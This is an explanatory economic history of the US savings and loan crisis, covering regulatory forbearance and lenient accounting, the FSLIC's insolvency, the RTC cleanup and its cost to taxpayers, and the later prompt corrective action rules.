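The Board first cut the minimum capital requirement, from 5 percent of insured deposits to 4 percent in November 1980 and to 3 percent in January 1982. A thrift could also calculate the requirement on its average deposits over five years, so the faster it grew, the less capital it needed for each dollar of deposits. If its deposits had grown in equal steps from $20 million to $100 million, the average was $60 million and it needed $1.8 million of capital, or 1.8 percent of its current deposits.

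The Board then changed what counted as capital by replacing generally accepted accounting principles with its own regulatory ones. From September 1981, a thrift that sold a $100,000 mortgage for $80,000 could spread the $20,000 loss over ten years and list the unrecorded part as an asset. A weak thrift could also issue a certificate to the FSLIC, receive a promissory note in return, and count the certificate as capital, usually without any cash changing hands. From late 1982, thrifts could also count increases in the value of their own office buildings as capital.

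The change with the largest effect was the Board's decision to let buyers of insolvent thrifts count "supervisory goodwill" toward their required capital. Suppose a healthy thrift takes over an insolvent one that has a single $100,000 mortgage at 8 percent and $100,000 of deposits. At current interest rates the mortgage is worth $80,000. The buyer pays nothing but takes on $100,000 of debt in exchange for $80,000 of assets. It records the $20,000 difference as an asset called goodwill.

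The borrower still owes $100,000, so the buyer records the $20,000 discount on the mortgage as income over the life of the loan, usually about ten years. The buyer must also write off the goodwill as an expense over time. Until July 1982 it had to do so over ten years, so each year $2,000 of expense offset $2,000 of income. The Board then allowed up to forty years, the limit under ordinary accounting. This cut the yearly expense to $500, and the buyer could report a profit of $1,500 a year for ten years even though the deal had earned it nothing.

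This helped the FSLIC because healthy thrifts would take over insolvent ones without asking it to cover the whole shortfall. Goodwill on thrifts' books rose from $7.9 billion in June 1982 to $22 billion in December 1983, when it made up 67 percent of the industry's regulatory capital.

The accounting rules greatly affected how much capital the 222 insolvent thrifts appeared to have. According to GAO, at the end of 1982 they reported to the Board $1.18 of capital for every $100 of assets. Under ordinary accounting they had a shortfall of $3.37, or $7.48 if goodwill was excluded.

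These rules also constrained the Board. Its enforcement powers depended on regulatory capital, the most generous measure, so it generally could not act until a thrift was insolvent by that measure. At the end of 1984, only 71 thrifts were insolvent by regulatory capital, while 695 were insolvent by tangible capital.

### From insolvent thrifts to an insolvent insurer

| | Insolvent thrifts still open | Their assets | Failures that year | FSLIC's cost per $100 of failed thrifts' assets | FSLIC reserves at year's end |
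|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 415 | $220 billion | 73 | $7 | $6.3 billion |
| 1983 | 515 | $285 billion | 51 | $3 | $6.4 billion |
| 1984 | 695 | $360 billion | 26 | $16 | $5.6 billion |
| 1985 | 705 | $358 billion | 54 | $33 | $4.6 billion |
| 1986 | 672 | $343 billion | 65 | $52 | −$6.3 billion |
| 1987 | 672 | $354 billion | 59 | $38 | −$13.7 billion |
| 1988 | 508 | $297 billion | 190 | $48 | −$75.0 billion |

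The first and last columns of figures come from the FDIC, which measures insolvency by tangible capital, and the cost per $100 is calculated from its estimates. In 1983 lower interest rates returned the industry to profit and the FSLIC's reserves stopped shrinking, so waiting seemed to be working. But insolvent thrifts held 35 percent of the industry's assets, and they were free to grow and to replace interest-rate risk with the risk of bad loans.

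By 1985 each failure cost far more. GAO suggested this might be because the FSLIC was saving money by liquidating only the thrifts it could not avoid closing, which were usually among the worst. But Bank Board officials told GAO that bad assets now caused virtually all the problems at troubled thrifts. A fall in interest rates restores the value of a sound mortgage but does little for a loan on an empty office building, so the original argument for waiting no longer applied to most thrifts that were still insolvent.

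From 1985 the Board removed the owners and managers of some of the worst thrifts, turned the thrifts into mutuals and hired new managers. By 1988 it had put more than 100 thrifts into this "management consignment program". This ended the old owners' chance to gamble or loot, but the thrifts stayed open, usually at a loss, and paid high rates to keep their deposits.

The collapse of property prices in the Southwest then pushed more thrifts into insolvency, and by the end of 1986, 225 were insolvent even by regulatory accounting. GAO's auditors counted the expected cost of thrifts that the FSLIC had not yet closed and declared the insurer insolvent. The FSLIC insured about $900 billion of deposits, but in April 1987 the Board's chairman testified that it had less than $1 billion in cash and short-term securities. The Board estimated that dealing with the cases it already knew about would cost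 $23.5 billion. GAO wrote that forbearance "may no longer be a matter of choice but a necessity".

In February 1987 the Board had already announced that it was unlikely to enforce the 3 percent capital minimum against well-managed thrifts in regions that depended on energy or farming, as long as their regulatory capital stayed above 0.5 percent.

Congress responded with the Competitive Equality Banking Act of 1987, which let the FSLIC borrow $10.8 billion, but no more than $3.75 billion in any twelve months. The thrift industry had fought hard against refinancing the FSLIC. The total was less than half of the Board's own estimate, and borrowing it would take almost three years. The Heritage Foundation's *How to Take Savings and Loans Off the Sick List* (1988) reported that by May 1988 GAO expected the rescue to cost $26 billion to $36 billion, and cited a private consultant's estimate of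 up to $64 billion.

That year the Board, under a new chairman, Danny Wall, tried to clear the backlog without cash. The FSLIC dealt with 222 thrifts holding $116 billion of assets, a broader count than the 190 failures in the table. In Texas it combined insolvent thrifts into groups and sold them to investors. It paid with promissory notes and guarantees. Some guarantees topped up the income from the thrifts' assets to an agreed rate, and others covered any fall in the assets' value. Buyers could also use the thrifts' losses to reduce their own taxes, a benefit that was due to expire at the end of the year and that the FSLIC advertised heavily.

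GAO estimated that the 1988 sales cost the FSLIC $38.6 billion, according to the Philadelphia Fed (1990). The true cost was higher, since the FSLIC's figures left out the lost taxes and by August 1990 the FDIC put the cost of the deals at $47 billion. DeGennaro and Thomson cite research showing that each dollar of tax benefits reduced the FSLIC's bill by 98 cents, so the tax breaks mostly shifted the cost to the Treasury. The FDIC concluded that the notes, guarantees and tax breaks made the deals more expensive than cash would have been. After the sales, 250 thrifts were still insolvent even by the Board's lenient accounting.

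### Edward Kane's explanation

The economist Edward Kane argued that the officials were gambling too. Taxpayers want an insolvent thrift closed when that is cheapest for them, but officials also care about their careers, and a closure puts the loss on the record while they are in charge. In the earlier example, closing the insolvent thrift at once costs the insurer $10 for certain. Leaving it open to gamble costs $28 on average, but there is a one-in-five chance that no loss ever appears, and a loss that does appear may not do so until a successor is in charge. Waiting can therefore benefit the official even though it raises the taxpayer's expected loss.

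Kane (1987), in *Dangers of Capital Forbearance*, blamed Congress as much as the FSLIC, because Congress would not give the insurer enough money or staff. Congress and the FSLIC together divided the industry into "the living and the living dead". Kane's name for the insolvent thrifts, zombies, is still used.

The obvious alternative explanation is that officials made an honest mistake about interest rates and then lacked the money to correct it. Thomson (1993), in *The Cost of Buying Time*, accepts that regulators could not have closed large numbers of thrifts in the early 1980s even if they had wanted to, because the president would not ask for the money and Congress would not provide it. The lack of money therefore explains the Bank Board's delay better than Kane's argument does, but his argument explains more about the people who kept the fund empty. The Treasury and the White House budget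 office urged the Board to use notes and other devices because these did not immediately raise the federal deficit. Someone trying to minimize the total cost would have had no reason to prefer them. The subject hardly came up in the 1988 presidential campaign, although the FSLIC was tens of billions of dollars in deficit. The FDIC attributes this partly to the fact that both parties were open to blame.

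Kane's theory also predicts that officials will underestimate the cost of closures. DeGennaro and Thomson report that between 1984 and 1987, the FSLIC's estimates of that cost were too low by 26 percent on average. This fits the theory, but falling property prices after each estimate could have produced the same error.

### What waiting cost

The cost of waiting is the difference between what the closures eventually cost and what they would have cost earlier. The estimates differ mainly in how they calculate the cost of earlier closure, which is hypothetical.

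Philip Bartholomew of the Congressional Budget Office studied 1,130 thrifts that the government dealt with between 1980 and 1990 or expected to deal with in 1991. He compared the cost of each with an estimate of what it would have cost when its tangible capital first fell below zero. He found that prompt closure could have saved as much as $66 billion in 1990 dollars. One critic accused him of simply subtracting each thrift's book value at insolvency from its final cost. A reply in American Banker pointed out that he had warned against that calculation in the study.

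A more serious problem is that Bartholomew looked only at thrifts that failed. A regulator in 1982 could not have known which insolvent thrifts would recover, so prompt closure would also have cost money on thrifts that would have recovered. Leaving them out understates the cost of prompt closure. He also did not fully adjust for time. Even after inflation, a dollar spent in 1981 costs more than a dollar spent in 1990 because of interest.

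DeGennaro and Thomson avoided both problems by starting from a fixed date. At the end of 1979, 996 of the 4,038 insured thrifts failed to meet their capital requirements. Regulators closed nine of these in 1980 and another 35 merged, which left 952.

1. They estimated what each thrift was worth at the market rates of December 1979. The method resembles the earlier calculation for a single mortgage, with an assumed life of twelve years instead of thirty. The thrifts' hidden losses exceeded their tangible capital by $7.4 billion.
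2. They set the cost at zero for the 55 thrifts that were still solvent on this measure and added the expense of closing the rest. Closing all the insolvent ones in 1980 would have cost $8.4 billion.
3. They followed the 952 thrifts until July 1992. By then the government had closed 361 of them directly, at an estimated cost of $49.7 billion.
4. They converted that sum to its value in mid-1980, using the interest rates on Treasury debt. It came to $20.3 billion.

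Delaying closure cost well over twice as much as prompt closure would have, a difference of about $12 billion in 1980 dollars. Under the assumptions least favorable to this conclusion, prompt closure would have cost $14.7 billion, and waiting still cost over $5 billion more. The estimate excludes 103 thrifts that merged with others that later failed, at a cost of $12.1 billion in 1980 dollars, because it was unclear how much of that cost the original thrifts had caused.

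Some of the gap has little to do with gambling by owners or officials. Interest rates kept rising until 1981, so closing the thrifts in 1980 would have avoided the resulting losses by luck. The sample also includes only thrifts that looked weak by book value. DeGennaro and Thomson suspect that many of the 3,000 others were also insolvent at market prices, so a regulator who applied the same test to every thrift would have needed far more than $8.4 billion. Still, $8.4 billion was not much more than the $6.5 billion the FSLIC had at the end of 1980, and the FSLIC never again came so close to being able to pay for its worst cases.

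Kane and Yu (1994), in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab for the FSLIC*, asked whether delaying closure still cost money in the second half of the 1980s. Lawrence White had argued that by 1986 it was too late to cut the losses by much. Kane and Yu estimated every thrift's market value at the end of each year from 1985 to 1989. The combined shortfall of the insolvent thrifts rose from $31.8 billion in 1985 to $50.7 billion in 1988.

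Kane and Yu also counted a cost that others had missed. When an insurer keeps an insolvent firm open, its guarantee replaces the capital the owners have lost. A private investor who put in that capital would demand a large share of any recovery. Kane and Yu assumed a return of 20 percent a year, which would have been $6.4 billion in 1986 alone. The FSLIC received almost nothing, because the private owners of a thrift that recovered kept most of the gain.

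On some assumptions, holding the insolvent thrifts from 1986 into 1987 made a profit, but holding them into 1988 lost money on every assumption in which the expense of selling a failed thrift stayed constant. Waiting no more than a year would have made money as often as it lost money, before counting the harm to healthy competitors. The total cost depends heavily on the expense of selling failed thrifts. Settling everything in 1989 would have cost about $120 billion if that expense was 9 percent of assets and $163 billion if it was 15 percent.

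George Benston and Mike Carhill used the same thrift reports but concluded that forbearance had been profitable for taxpayers. They found that many troubled thrifts had not taken excessive risks. That usefully corrects the picture of an industry full of gamblers, but large losses at a few thrifts that did gamble are enough to make forbearance lose money overall. Most of the evidence is against their conclusion. One study that Thomson cites found that the number of months a thrift had been insolvent was the most important influence on the cost of closing it, though the worst thrifts may have stayed open longer because they were harder to sell.

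### The thrifts that recovered

The strongest evidence for delaying closure is that some weak thrifts improved. GAO identified the thrifts that were weak at the end of 1982 and followed them until September 1986, after four years of falling interest rates and economic growth.

| Condition in September 1986 | Insolvent in 1982 (222 thrifts) | Solvent with capital under 3% in 1982 (916 thrifts) |
|---|---|---|
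| Capital above 3% | 30 | 280 |
| Solvent, capital under 3% | 35 | 280 |
| Insolvent | 80 | 186 |
| Closed, merged or reorganized | 77 | 170 |

Only 30 of the insolvent thrifts, or 14 percent, had rebuilt their capital to 3 percent, and 25 of those were also profitable. Among the weak thrifts, which still had some capital in 1982, 31 percent reached 3 percent. Time therefore helped weak thrifts more than insolvent ones, perhaps because owners with something left to lose take more care. But a thrift with capital of 2 percent also needs less new capital to reach 3 percent, and the figures cannot separate the two explanations. Most of the weak thrifts still fell short of 3 percent, and a fifth of them became insolvent despite unusually good conditions.

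DeGennaro and Thomson found similar results over a longer period. Of their 952 thrifts, 186 were still independent in 1992, and another 205 had merged with institutions that survived. But 60 of the 186 had tangible capital below 4 percent, including 17 below 2 percent. Only 126 of the original 952, or 13 percent, were both independent and adequately capitalized after twelve years.

### The mutual savings banks

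The mutual savings banks had suffered the same interest-rate losses as the thrifts, and their insurer, the FDIC, also practiced forbearance. The FDIC used the net worth certificates that Congress authorized in 1982 more widely than the Bank Board did, and GAO found that the Board's version would give each institution less help. Yet the savings banks' failures cost a small fraction of what the thrifts' failures cost.

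The FDIC attached conditions when it delayed closing weak savings banks. It restricted their growth, made less use of accounting that made them look healthier, and closed or merged the ones it judged could not recover. When it arranged a merger, it guaranteed the buyer a market rate of return on the old low-interest assets and usually required the failed bank's senior officials to resign. The national commission credited the better result partly to the growth limits and stricter accounting. A savings bank that could not grow could not double its bets, so delay mostly helped the insurer.

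But the FDIC had other advantages. Most of its customers were commercial banks, which the rise in interest rates had hurt much less than savings banks, so it had the money to close savings banks and could be selective about which to keep open. The savings banks were also mutuals, with no shareholders to profit from risky bets, and most were in the Northeast, far from the Texas property crash. Many New England savings banks converted to shareholder ownership later in the decade and then took part in a property boom and bust there. Forbearance therefore need not be ruinous, but the FSLIC could not have copied the FDIC's policy without similar funds.

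### Prompt corrective action

Congress concluded that regulators should have less discretion. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 introduced prompt corrective action, a set of steps that regulators must take as a bank's or thrift's capital falls. The rules took effect in December 1992. The table gives the original thresholds for capital as a share of total assets. Institutions also had to meet thresholds that gave more weight to riskier assets.

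| Category | Capital | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | No restrictions |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% to 5% | The bank needs the FDIC's permission to take brokered deposits |
| Undercapitalized | Under 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, and regulators limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Under 3% | Regulators must also act more forcefully, for example by requiring a sale of shares or a merger, limiting deposit rates or replacing managers |
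| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible capital of 2% or less | Regulators must take the bank over within 90 days, unless they agree that another course would work better |

The last step addresses both problems Kane described. Regulators close the bank while its owners still have a little to lose, and an official who delays has to justify it. The law also required the FDIC to choose the cheapest way of handling a failure and raised its borrowing limit at the Treasury to $30 billion. Without money, the closure rule would have been useless in 1982, when the average thrift, with tangible capital of 0.5 percent, would have been in the bottom category.

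The 2008 financial crisis was the policy's first severe test. Between 2008 and 2010, 322 banks and thrifts failed. Congress's audit office reported in 2011 that the insurance fund had lost money on every bank that went through the steps because of low capital and then failed. As a share of assets, the losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had not gone through the steps. Counting only failures understates the policy's benefits, as it did in Bartholomew's study, because it misses the banks that raised capital to avoid the next step. But the 2 percent line was supposed to leave a cushion that would prevent most losses, and it clearly did not.

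The weak point is how capital is measured. Banks recognize bad loans only gradually in their accounts, so a bank that reports 2 percent capital may actually have capital far below zero. Regulators can also still help a bank look healthier than it is. IndyMac, a California thrift, failed in July 2008 at a cost of more than $10 billion. Two months earlier, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had replaced the Bank Board in 1989, had let it count $18 million of new capital as if the money had arrived in March. This kept IndyMac in the top capital category.

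The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 exposed the same weakness, and as with the thrifts around 1980, the losses came from rising interest rates. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term, fixed-rate bonds when rates were low. Rates rose steeply in 2022, and by the end of the year the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than its accounts showed. Its parent company had about $16 billion of capital. Subtracting the loss would have left capital of about half of 1 percent of assets, but the rules did not require this, and the bank counted as well capitalized. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion. Regulators closed the bank the next day, without having taken any of the steps in the table. The FDIC first estimated its loss at $20 billion.

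Federal regulators have since loosened the thresholds for the largest banks. Since 2018 the insured banks in the biggest American groups had needed capital equal to at least 6 percent of a broad measure of exposure, which includes some commitments off the balance sheet, to count as well capitalized. In November 2025 they replaced this with a requirement of between 3.5 and 4 percent, effective in April 2026. A bank that falls short now faces limits on dividends and bonuses but does not drop into a lower capital category. Supporters argued that the old rule discouraged banks from holding safe Treasury bonds because it required as much capital for them as for risky loans. Treasury bonds carry little risk of default, but long-term ones can lose a good deal of value when interest rates rise, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank.

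In the same month the regulators proposed easing the simpler capital rule that small banks can choose. The proposal would lower the ratio at which these banks count as well capitalized from 9 to 8 percent, and give those that fall below it four quarters instead of two to recover before losing that status. This is mild forbearance, for banks that still have far more capital than the thrifts of 1982 did.

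## What the cleanup cost and what caused it

At the end of 1988 the FSLIC had a $75 billion deficit, and the government was still legally bound to repay insured depositors. The Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act became law on 9 August 1989, six months after President Bush announced his cleanup plan. The Act put taxpayers' money into closing thrifts for the first time.

### The 1989 law and the Resolution Trust Corporation

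The law abolished the FSLIC and the Bank Board. A new fund, run by the FDIC, took over the FSLIC's debts, including the notes and guarantees the FSLIC had given buyers in 1988. A second fund insured the thrifts that remained. The Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) dealt with the thrifts that failed from January 1989 until June 1995.

The RTC usually ran a failed thrift for a while, then paid a healthy bank or thrift to take over its deposits and sold the remaining assets. Suppose a thrift owes depositors $100 million and its assets will sell for $78 million. The RTC has to find $100 million at once, recovers $78 million over the following years and permanently loses $22 million. It therefore borrowed temporarily from an arm of the Treasury and covered its losses mainly with money from Congress. A loss of 22 percent was about average. According to GAO's *Financial Audit* (1996), the RTC closed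 747 thrifts with $402 billion of assets at an estimated cost of $87.9 billion, and protected 25 million accounts. It hired thousands of private contractors to manage and sell the assets, and GAO thought the RTC's early supervision of them was too weak for anyone to be sure it had recovered all it should have.

The 1989 law gave the RTC $50 billion for losses. The Treasury supplied $18.8 billion and the regional Home Loan Banks $1.2 billion. The other $30 billion came from bonds that a new body, the Resolution Funding Corporation, sold to the public. To repay the principal, the Home Loan Banks and the new insurance fund spent about $2.4 billion on Treasury securities that paid no interest but would be worth $30 billion when the bonds fell due, thirty or forty years later. Interest on the bonds came to $2.6 billion a year. The Home Loan Banks paid $300 million of that and taxpayers paid the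 rest.

This arrangement kept $30 billion out of the federal deficit, because the budget counted the bond money as income that offset the RTC's spending. But investors wanted a higher rate on these bonds than on Treasury bonds. Reischauer (1990), then director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), told a House committee that the arrangement disguised the cost of the cleanup and added about $2 billion to it.

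The $50 billion was not enough. Congress added $30 billion in March 1991 and $25 billion that December. The RTC could commit the $25 billion only until 1 April 1992, and it had used $6.7 billion by then. Congress did not release the other $18.3 billion until December 1993. The RTC took over 144 thrifts in 1991, 59 in 1992 and nine in 1993. Fewer thrifts were in trouble by then, but the CBO also blamed the slowdown on the failure of Congress and the administration to agree on funding. The government was leaving weak thrifts open for lack of money, as it had in 1983.

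### Who paid

Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut, two FDIC staff members, compiled the fullest accounts of the costs as of the end of 1999. From 1986 to 1995, the FSLIC and the RTC dealt with 1,043 thrifts holding $519 billion in assets.

| Billions of dollars | Total | Taxpayers | Thrift industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSLIC failures (296 thrifts) | 63.0 | 41.0 | 22.0 |
| RTC failures (747 thrifts) | 82.7 | 75.6 | 7.1 |
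| Tax breaks for buyers of failed thrifts | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Extra interest on the Resolution Funding Corporation's bonds | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total (differences due to rounding) | 152.9 | 123.8 | 29.1 |

Taxpayers paid 81 percent of the cleanup's cost. The thrift industry paid about a third of the FSLIC's losses, through the FSLIC's reserves, insurance premiums and $8.2 billion of bonds sold from 1987, but only 9 percent of the RTC's. By then there was little left to collect from the industry, and Reischauer warned in 1990 that taking more might endanger the healthy thrifts.

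Commercial banks had nothing to do with the crisis but paid some of the industry's share. Thrifts were supposed to pay the interest on the $8.2 billion of bonds, which came to $793 million a year until the bonds matured between 2017 and 2019. But fewer and fewer thrifts owed this charge, and in 1995 the interest took about 69 percent of the premiums they paid. In 1996 Congress spread the charge across all institutions insured by the FDIC, including commercial banks, which the failed insurer had never covered.

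The accounts begin in 1986 because until then the FSLIC had covered its losses from its own fund. The FDIC estimates that the failures of 1980 to 1985 cost an additional $12 billion or so.

### Why the published figures differ so much

GAO's total for the same period was $160.1 billion, of which taxpayers paid $132.1 billion. GAO made its estimate at the end of 1995, when the RTC still had assets to sell and expected to lose another $6.6 billion. The RTC had set aside generous reserves while property prices were falling. When prices recovered, it needed less than it had reserved, and by 1999 the estimated cost of the failures it handled was $5.2 billion lower. Smaller changes to the FSLIC's costs and the tax breaks account for most of the rest of the gap.

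Other writers put the cost as high as $500 billion, mostly because they counted interest as well as the money borrowed. Curry and Shibut compare this mistake to counting mortgage interest as part of the price of a house. A buyer who borrows $100,000 for thirty years at 10 percent will pay the lender $315,925, but the house still costs $100,000. The other $215,925 is interest for paying later, and a dollar paid in thirty years is worth much less than a dollar today. Governments also leave interest out of the cost of a weapons system or a school lunch program.

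Adding interest raises GAO's cost figure for the cleanup from $160.1 billion to about $481 billion. Interest on the two special bond issues will total $111.8 billion. If the Treasury also borrowed all the $99.3 billion that Congress appropriated, at 7 percent for thirty years, it would pay about $209 billion in interest. GAO published the interest because future budgets would have to cover it, but warned readers not to add it to the cost.

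The $152.9 billion does include interest that built up before the government paid. An insolvent thrift had to keep paying its depositors interest on money it had already lost, so its shortfall grew each year.

Official forecasts also changed a great deal while the cleanup was under way. They are easiest to compare for the RTC alone.

| Date | Whose estimate | Cost of the RTC's failures |
|---|---|---|
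| August 1989 | Treasury | $50 billion |
| September 1990 | CBO | about $150 billion |
| June 1991 | Treasury and RTC | $100 billion to $160 billion |
| Final year of the cleanup | Treasury | $120 billion |
| End of 1995 | GAO | $87.9 billion |
| End of 1999 | Curry and Shibut | $82.7 billion |

The first estimate assumed that the RTC would receive a little over 400 thrifts with $200 billion of assets. Within a year the administration expected 700 or 800 thrifts with more than $400 billion. The CBO had also expected too few failures; Blum (1989), its acting director, told the Senate in March that about 350 thrifts were insolvent and perhaps 150 more soon would be. Forecasters relied on the thrifts' own reports, which lenient accounting and infrequent examinations had made unreliable. The RTC found much larger losses when it examined the assets. William Seidman, who ran both the FDIC and the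 RTC, later wrote that within three months it was clear the problem was far worse than anyone in government had thought.

The later forecasts were too high because interest rates fell and the economy recovered, which reduced the number of failures and raised the prices of the assets the RTC had to sell. The CBO estimated the cost of the whole crisis at $215 billion, including failures the new insurance fund was expected to face. It expected as few as 1,400 thrifts to survive, but 1,645 remained at the end of 1995. Congress found it hard to agree on how much money to provide because the estimates kept changing.

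### The goodwill lawsuits

The $152.9 billion does not include the cost of a dispute that the 1989 law created. The Bank Board had let buyers of insolvent thrifts count supervisory goodwill toward their required capital, and the law made them stop within five years. Many buyers suddenly had too little capital, so regulators closed some of them, and others had to sell assets and shrink.

The buyers sued, arguing that the government had broken its contracts. On 1 July 1996 the Supreme Court ruled for three of them in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* and sent the cases back to a lower court to decide the damages. By July 2000 there were 141 suits. Courts had awarded about $1 billion in eight of them, the government had settled five more for $135 million, and 103 were still waiting for trial. The FDIC had taken over the claims of about 40 failed thrifts and was itself suing the federal government.

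The CBO had projected payments of $9 billion from 1997 to 2002. In an article for Econlib, the banking consultant Bert Ely guessed that the cases still open at the end of 2004 would cost another $5 billion to $10 billion. Both forecasts assumed large awards, but an appeals court threw out the largest, the $908.9 million that Glendale Federal, a California thrift, won in 1999. The thrift eventually received about $381 million. Even another $10 billion would add less than 7 percent to the cost of the cleanup.

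Curry and Shibut left the lawsuits out of their total because they arose from a change in the law rather than from the thrifts' failure. That reasoning is too generous to the FSLIC, which had offered buyers goodwill in place of cash. The damages are therefore partly the price of takeovers that had seemed to cost it nothing.

### Money transferred and resources wasted

Taxpayers lost $123.8 billion, but the country did not become poorer by the same amount. Suppose a thrift lends $10 million to build an office block that turns out to be worth $6 million. The country has used $10 million of labor and materials to make something worth $6 million, so it is $4 million poorer. If the thrift instead lends the $10 million to a developer who buys land worth $6 million, the thrift loses the same $4 million, but the country is no poorer because the seller of the land gains $4 million.

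Many of the thrifts' losses on old mortgages were transfers of this second kind. A family that had borrowed at 8 percent kept its low payments when rates rose to 12 percent, so it gained what the thrift lost. Savers who collected unusually high interest from insolvent thrifts gained too. Reischauer pointed out that many of these savers lived in the Northeast and Midwest, while the empty buildings were concentrated in the Southwest, so it is hard to say which regions won or lost.

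The payments of the 1990s were also transfers. The economic damage had occurred earlier, when the thrifts made the bad loans. Depositors of a closed thrift were no richer after being paid, since they had the same savings in a different institution. The Treasury borrowed money from investors and gave it to depositors, who mostly put it back into banks or securities. Reischauer therefore argued that the RTC's spending did little to stimulate the economy or raise interest rates, and that Congress should ignore most of it when judging whether the deficit was on target.

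According to Thomson, a 1992 CBO study estimated this damage at $200 billion of lost national output between 1981 and 1990, in 1990 dollars, and nearly $500 billion by 2000. The total keeps rising because wasted capital reduces output every year. If $10 billion spent on empty offices would have earned 10 percent a year in a factory, the country loses $1 billion of output each year for as long as the factory would have lasted. This $500 billion is unrelated to the $500 billion reached by adding interest to the cleanup bill. Adding lost output to the $152.9 billion bill would count some losses twice, because part of that bill is for the same empty buildings.

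Patric Hendershott and Edward Kane estimated in 1991 that surplus commercial buildings had cost $124 billion to $150 billion more than they were worth. They blamed much of the building boom on the decision to leave insolvent thrifts open. But commercial banks also lent heavily to developers, and tax law encouraged building, so the thrifts were responsible for only part of this waste.

*The Macroeconomic Consequences of the Savings and Loan Debacle* (Manchester and McKibbin, 1994) uses a model of several national economies to draw a similar distinction between the lost capital, the effects of different ways of paying for the loss, and the shift of the burden between generations when the government borrows.

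### How much each cause contributed

Curry and Shibut list ten causes of the crisis but do not assign any of them a share of the cost. Ely names fifteen government policies as causes. Few people have tried to divide the cost among the causes, partly because they worked together. For example, a Texas thrift might have become insolvent when interest rates rose, stayed open because the FSLIC had no money, lent to developers because new laws allowed it, and lost everything when oil prices collapsed. Removing any one of these causes would have prevented most of the loss, so each could be blamed for most of it, and the shares would add up to far more than 100 percent.

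**Interest rates.** In 1981 the average thrift was paying depositors one percentage point more than it earned on its mortgages. Ely estimates that by mid-1982 the industry owed $100 billion more than its mortgages and other assets would have sold for, a gap equal to 15 percent of its debts. Kane reached a similar figure for the FSLIC's losses, and Richard Pratt, who had chaired the Bank Board at the time, supported it before Congress in 1990. Much of the loss disappeared when rates fell, so the $100 billion does not account for two thirds of the final bill, but hundreds of thrifts stayed insolvent.

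**Oil and property.** At the end of 1987, unprofitable Texas thrifts accounted for 62 percent of all U.S. thrift losses, which suggests that the regional slump mattered a lot. Many Texas commercial banks failed too. Ely notes that until the 1980s, laws against interstate branching kept thrifts from spreading their risk, so a local slump could ruin them. But thrifts also helped cause the slump by financing unneeded offices, and the RTC's assets included many projects outside the failed thrifts' home markets. Nobody seems to have worked out how large the losses would have been if oil prices had held steady.

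Under the 1981 tax law, the owner of a $1 million office building (not counting the land) could write off its cost over fifteen years, or about $67,000 a year. That saved an investor in the 50 percent tax bracket about $33,000 a year, even if the building was half empty. The 1986 tax law stretched the write-off period to 31.5 years, cut the top tax rate to 28 percent and stopped most investors from deducting losses on such buildings from their salaries. Buildings that had attracted investors mainly for the deduction were then worth much less. Ely argues that the first law caused overbuilding and the second made the crash worse. The timing fits, and the laws help explain why so much was built. But careful lenders faced the same laws, so the laws cannot explain why some thrifts lent so much more than others to the same kinds of developer.

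**Fraud.** Ely puts the cost of crime at $5 billion, or 3 percent of the total. A study by James Barth, Philip Bartholomew and Carol Labich, which Thomson cites, put it at about 10 percent, but that figure is based on thrifts that the FSLIC dealt with in 1988 and does not cover the 747 that went to the RTC. The thrifts on Akerlof and Romer's list cost $54 billion, more than a third of the total, but not all of that was due to fraud.

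Ely's figure is low partly because he assumes that crime costs taxpayers money only at a thrift that is already insolvent, which would make the regulators' failure to close it the real cause. But owners can also loot a solvent thrift. Lincoln was solvent when Charles Keating bought it, and its failure alone cost more than half of what Ely attributes to crime across the entire industry. Some of that loss came from bad investments, but 3 percent is probably still too low if one thrift accounts for so much. The RTC recovered $2.4 billion in claims against the officers, directors, lawyers and accountants of failed thrifts, but many of those claims could have involved negligence rather than crime, and criminal courts recovered only $26 million.

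In 1993 the National Commission on Financial Institution Reform, Recovery and Enforcement, which Congress had set up to investigate the crisis, called federal insurance of risky institutions a "fundamental condition necessary for collapse". It added that raising the insurance limit in 1980 had made matters worse. Neither judgment is an estimate of how much of the cleanup cost was due to insurance, and no insured thrift failed in 14 of the years before 1980.

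In *The impact of federal deposit insurance on savings and loan failures*, Cebula used yearly data from 1965 to 1989 to test whether more thrifts failed when the insurance limit was higher, after allowing for inflation, the recession of 1981 and 1982, the price of oil, interest rates and other influences. The idea was that a higher limit lets a weak thrift attract more insured money to gamble with.

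The test covers only 25 years, and the insurance limit rose in just four of them. The biggest increase came in 1980, when interest rates were soaring and Congress was removing the ceilings on deposit rates, so the data can hardly separate the effects of the three changes. The test counts a thrift as failed only once regulators had closed it, so the yearly figures leave out hundreds of insolvent thrifts that were still open.

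Ely thinks the higher limit made it only slightly easier for insolvent thrifts to raise money, because under the old limit of $40,000 a saver with $200,000 to insure would have needed accounts at five thrifts instead of two.

Researchers have had more success measuring the cost of delay. Bartholomew estimated that delay cost $66 billion, about two fifths of the final bill, though the bill covers a slightly different group of thrifts from the one he studied. In DeGennaro and Thomson's sample, delay accounted for nearly three fifths of what the failures eventually cost. Ely attributes more than half of the total to compound interest alone on losses that thrifts had already suffered, not counting any new bad loans.

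### Comparing 1983 with the final bill

The final bill was $153 billion, about six times the $25 billion that the National Commission said it would have cost to close the insolvent thrifts in early 1983. The $128 billion difference may not all be the result of letting owners gamble.

Part of the gap is interest. If the government had borrowed $25 billion in early 1983 at 9 percent, roughly what it paid on long-term debt over those years, it would have owed about $50 billion, a third of the final bill, by the end of 1990. That date is the middle of the period that Curry and Shibut's accounts cover.

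The $25 billion is also a rough guess, because it depends on the Commission's assumption of a 10 percent shortfall. The failures of 1982 cost the FSLIC only $7 per $100 of assets, but it was covering part of the losses with goodwill instead of cash. Ely put the shortfall for the entire industry that year, including the solvent thrifts, at 15 percent, though interest rates fell soon afterward. If 15 percent was still right for early 1983, closure would have cost about $37 billion, which would have grown to about $75 billion by the end of 1990, or half the final bill. Ely's claim that more than half of the bill was interest would require an even larger initial shortfall or growth faster than 9 percent a year. Faster growth is possible, because insolvent thrifts paid more for deposits than the Treasury paid on its bonds.

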